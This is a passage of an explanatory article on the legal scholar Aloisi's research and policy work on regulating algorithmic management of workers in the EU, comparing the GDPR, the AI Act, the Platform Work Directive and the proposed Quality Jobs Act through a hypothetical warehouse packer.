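In their other, more hopeful addition, Aloisi and De Stefano called the present use of AI a missed opportunity, because the technology could make workplaces more democratic and support new forms of participation. Shift allocation is a plausible example. Aloisi has described software that assigns shifts to domestic cleaners and pushes them to work at an unsustainable pace. Similar software could collect the cleaners' preferences, let them swap shifts and cap their workload at a level negotiated by their representatives.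 But the employer buys the system and decides what it should optimise, so better software alone would probably not give the cleaners a say.

Aloisi and De Stefano therefore called for a structural rethinking of how workplaces govern technology. They judged existing safeguards, from data protection to information and consultation rights, "ill-equipped" for the change and criticised what they saw as an illusion of procedural compliance. This was a marked change of emphasis for Aloisi, whose thesis had argued that courts should fully apply existing law before legislators added to it. The warehouse company, for example, could tell its packers about the system, assess the risks on paper and consult their representatives while still expecting thirty boxes every ten minutes.

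## Which rules should limit algorithmic management?

Companies may be able to follow the existing rules on paper and still overwork people. Aloisi has worked on what the law should require of them, both as a scholar and as an adviser to the public bodies that write or influence the rules.

### Studies for public bodies

His first client was the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, for which he and De Stefano wrote their study of the legal framework for labour platforms in 2017–18. In 2018 he also wrote about the collective rights of workers outside standard employment for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and contributed to a study for Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. The Eurofound study compared three common types of platform work and found that conditions varied considerably between them, which fits the comparison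 of platforms in his thesis.

The Commission's employment department then hired teams that included him. In 2019 his team gathered evidence on platform workers' conditions. In 2022–23 he worked on a study of algorithmic management in workplaces generally, with the consultancy Visionary Analytics and Nastazja Potocka-Sionek, a labour lawyer who became a regular co-author. He also wrote a 2023 working paper for the ILO with Nicola Countouris of University College London and Silvia Rainone. "An unfinished task?" compared the draft Platform Work Directive with existing EU and international labour standards.

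IE University says that policy documents and court rulings cite his work. One such document is the European Parliament's 2025 resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, which lists the 2022–23 study among the material Parliament took into account. The list is long, so inclusion doesn't show that the study changed anyone's views.

According to the resolution, a computer program monitors the performance of 26.5% of EU workers, and estimates of the share of companies that use some form of algorithmic management range from a quarter to 80%. Such a wide range suggests that researchers are not all counting the same thing.

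### One warehouse under three laws

Consider again the packer whose employer expects thirty boxes every ten minutes, and suppose the company handles her data properly.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 entitles her to know that the system exists and broadly how it works, and to see the data it holds about her. It also restricts the reuse of data for new purposes. Aloisi considers it a solid tool against employers who know far more than their staff, but "riddled with exceptions". For example, it restricts decisions made by software alone, but it is unclear how much a manager must do before a decision falls outside that restriction. Glancing at the score and signing the warning might be enough. Companies can also justify processing data by citing a contract that requires it or their own "legitimate interest".

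Even if judges closed these gaps, the packer might not gain much. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), Aloisi and De Stefano pointed out that a system can satisfy data-protection law and still impose unreasonable targets. The GDPR can help her find out that the target is thirty, but it doesn't entitle her to a lower one.

The AI Act classes certain AI systems as high-risk, including those that companies use to recruit, monitor or evaluate workers. Most of its duties fall on the developers of these systems. Employers mainly have to inform workers beforehand and ensure human oversight, as Pape explains in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a July 2026 briefing for members of the European Parliament. EU legislators have postponed these duties for employment systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

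Whether the Act will cover the packer depends on how the tool works. A program that learns from past shifts how fast she ought to pack is probably AI. A program that counts her boxes and compares the total with a number a manager typed in may fall outside the Act's definition, though she would notice no difference. Even if the Act applies, her target may stay at thirty while the tool counts accurately and a supervisor oversees it.

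The Platform Work Directive offers more protection. It limits the data that platforms may process and gives people the right to be informed about automated systems, to contest significant decisions and to have a human review them. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms also may not use these systems in ways that put undue pressure on their employees, which is the closest any of the three laws comes to limiting targets.

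But the packer doesn't work through a platform, so she gets none of these rights. Once the self-employed courier's country has applied the directive, she will have clearer rights against the software that manages her than a warehouse employee with a permanent contract.

### How much the directive adds

*De-gigging the labour market?* (Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek, 2022) traces how algorithmic management, which was not part of the original plan for the directive, came to be included. In 2021 the Commission consulted unions and employers in two rounds. Algorithmic management was one of seven possible areas for action at the start and one of three main concerns by the end, alongside employment status and cross-border work.

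The two authors thought the draft rules were promising and necessary, especially for self-employed people, but insufficient. They also judged the draft's protection "not far from" what platform workers would have if the law treated them as ordinary employees. This implies that employees already had much of what the draft offered, which is awkward for Aloisi's later argument that the EU should extend the directive's lessons to ordinary employment.

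The final directive is stronger than the draft, however. Among other things, it adds a requirement that a human make any decision to close an account. Ordinary employees' protection also depends heavily on national law, in which Aloisi and Gramano had already found loopholes. So the directive would probably add much protection for some packers and little for others.

In *Straddling Two Horses*, Aloisi, Potocka-Sionek and Ratti (2025) described the final text of the Platform Work Directive as a unique combination of digital and social regulation, reached after a tense seven-year debate. They argued that it had important implications for algorithmic management in general, although it covers only platforms. *Algorithmic Management in the Platform Work Directive*, an article in a comparative labour-law journal, concluded that the directive generally improves on the GDPR for workers but leaves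 some points unclear, mainly the legal grounds for processing data and the rules on transparency.

### Using the existing laws together

Before calling for a new law, Aloisi looked for ways to make fuller use of existing ones. In a 2024 article, *Regulating Algorithmic Management at Work in the European Union*, he argued that lawyers had analysed the subject too narrowly, one field of law at a time and usually after harm had occurred. He proposed using data protection, equality law and collective rights together.

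Suppose the packer's pregnant colleague also falls behind and receives a warning. She knows only her own score, but she can use the GDPR to request her data and an explanation of the scoring. If other packers do the same and share the results with their union, the union may find that pregnant workers receive far more warnings than others. Under EU equality law, evidence that suggests discrimination shifts the burden of proof to the employer, who then has to justify the target.

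One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to understand the code. Aloisi wanted to move attention from the inside of the "black box" to its consequences, which workers and courts can observe. He also called workers' involvement a "force multiplier". Workers' representatives could pool information for lawsuits, negotiate over whether a company adopts a tool, and help design it. The GDPR allows collective agreements on employees' data.

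Equality law is valuable for the pregnant worker, but it does much less for the packer at the next station because it helps only when a target is harder on a protected group. If thirty boxes is too many for everyone, nobody has suffered discrimination. Aloisi has also acknowledged that software can sort people by traits that don't match any legally protected characteristic, that evidence is hard to get, and that enforcement mostly depends on someone complaining.

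### The case for a new law

By then, Aloisi had also started to campaign for legislation. In September 2024, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked Roxana Mînzatu, the incoming employment commissioner, to prepare an initiative on algorithmic management. Aloisi, De Stefano, Countouris, Potocka-Sionek and Ratti were among the 35 academics who responded in Social Europe's *Open Letter*.

The letter's signatories asked for a directive that would ban particularly harmful practices, require transparency, let workers challenge automated decisions, and give workers' representatives rights to information and consultation. They complained that the AI Act gave individuals no meaningful rights and left little room for negotiation between employers and workers.

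*From 'general' to 'context-specific' data protection for workers* (2025), which Aloisi co-wrote for the *European Labour Law Journal*, treats the Platform Work Directive as a targeted refinement of the GDPR that clears up some of its ambiguities. The article's main objection to general data-protection law is that it is poorly suited to the unequal power and information at work. It recommends a law specific to employment that combines data-protection principles with labour law.

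*Regulating AI at Work*, a June 2026 policy brief from the University of Oxford, reached similar conclusions. It found that workplace rules left the harms largely unaddressed and set out eight options for regulation. The brief is not quite independent support, since it draws on work led by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, who also signed the open letter.

Aloisi and De Stefano published their most detailed list of demands on 30 November 2026, in the article on negotiating tables. They wanted employers to assess the risks to health, equality, autonomy and collective rights before introducing a system and for as long as they use it. They also wanted the law to ban intrusive surveillance and any monitoring of union activity, guarantee independent human review, and require companies to suspend harmful systems. Under their proposal, employers would remain responsible for software they buy, and the vendor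 would be responsible for its flaws.

Someone would then have to assess whether thirty boxes was safe before the packer started. The employer would carry out that assessment, so a good answer would not be guaranteed. This is probably why the two authors put so much weight on bargaining. The open letter had asked for consultation, but they now argued that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed. They wanted collective bargaining to cover both the decision to introduce a system and its design. A union could then negotiate over the number of boxes, but only in workplaces where it is strong enough.

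Some of their evidence only weakly supports their proposal. They cited an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains from new technology. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the experiment tested consultation, which they consider inadequate. They also cited a survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies used AI or algorithmic management. That figure includes companies that use AI for purposes unrelated to managing staff, so it may overstate how many use algorithms to manage workers.

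### The case against, from two sides

Employers' organisations have long argued that existing law is sufficient. During the consultations on platform work, they and the platforms agreed that people should be able to understand algorithms, get human oversight and seek redress, but said existing rules already guaranteed this. Unions answered that the GDPR was too general and that the planned AI Act did not reflect the particular nature of employment. In its own assessment, the Commission agreed with the unions about platform workers.

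BusinessEurope, which represents employers at EU level, has a similar view on the wider question. Pape reports that it considers European jobs generally good, and much better than those in other regions, and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. Some evidence supports the worry about red tape. In its resolution calling for a directive, Parliament also noted that 64% of small and medium-sized companies regard regulatory obstacles or administrative burdens as their biggest problem.

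Employers have a better argument in health and safety law. A 1989 EU framework directive already requires them to protect workers' safety and health in every aspect related to work. If packing thirty boxes every ten minutes injures or exhausts people, the company may already be breaking that law, even if it complies with the GDPR. An analysis limited to the three digital laws can therefore understate the packer's legal protection.

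But the duty is very general. The 1989 directive contains nothing specific about software that sets the pace of work, so the packer or a labour inspector would have to connect her exhaustion to the target. A rule against undue pressure from automated systems, like the one for platforms, would make that connection explicit. This seems a fairly modest addition, and it is easier to defend against complaints about red tape than a long list of new procedures.

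Employers could also cite Aloisi's own work against his position. He and Potocka-Sionek warned in 2022 that partly overlapping rules could increase legal uncertainty, and he found in his 2025 article that the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act sometimes conflict. Another law could make this worse unless it states clearly which rule prevails.

A second argument against new rules is that software may treat workers more consistently than managers do. Parliament's resolution lists greater consistency and objectivity among the possible benefits, and in an OECD survey 60% of managers said that algorithmic management improved their decisions. Aloisi replied in his 2024 article that enthusiasts compare the best that software might one day do with the worst that managers do now. A biased program can also affect everyone it scores, rather than just one supervisor's team. Nearly two-thirds of the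 managers in the OECD survey also had concerns, such as unclear accountability for wrong decisions, which suggests that even satisfied users see a case for some rules.

Critics from the opposite direction argue that the EU has chosen the wrong kind of law. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a blog post about the Commission's plans to simplify its digital rules, argues that the GDPR and the AI Act follow a consumer logic and cannot replace labour law. Critics who describe the AI Act as product-safety regulation make much the same point. The Act mostly regulates whether the maker built a scoring tool properly, much as other EU laws regulate machines, but a properly built tool can still enforce a bad target.

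The post also uses the Commission's proposed change to the GDPR to show why the choice matters. Under the change, a company could let software alone take a decision that is necessary for a contract, even if a human could have taken it. The packer's employer might then no longer need the manager's signature on her warning, although she could still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The Commission made the proposal largely to help European companies compete in AI, but it would also affect workers because their protection depends on a general data protection law.

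This objection to relying on the strategy Aloisi set out in 2024 is serious, and he now largely accepts it. In the November 2026 article, he and De Stefano wrote that privacy law was not designed to protect workers' rights. They still regard the GDPR as indispensable, which seems right while most employees have nothing better.

### The directive's deadline and the Quality Jobs Act

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) called on them to do so urgently. On the deadline, the Commission was still urging them to apply it "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Some platform workers will evidently have to wait for rights that the EU agreed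 on in 2024.

The new law Aloisi wants for other workers may come through the Quality Jobs Act, which von der Leyen announced in 2025. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a second round of consultation with unions and employers, which ran until 28 September. Its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five areas under consultation. The aim is to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring.

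The Act might not consist entirely of binding law. Angene (2026) noted in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* that in late August it was still unclear whether the Commission would propose new measures in all five areas. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) worried about the non-legislative options in the consultation. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, it said that experience showed such measures would not bring the necessary change.

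Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December. On 7 December, the Slovak news site Teraz.sk reported in *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) that the Commission was now due to publish the Act on 15 December and that unions were asking it to rework the text.

After publication, Parliament and the national governments would still have to agree on a final version. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for applying it came five years later. At the same pace, the packer would get her new rights around the end of 2031.
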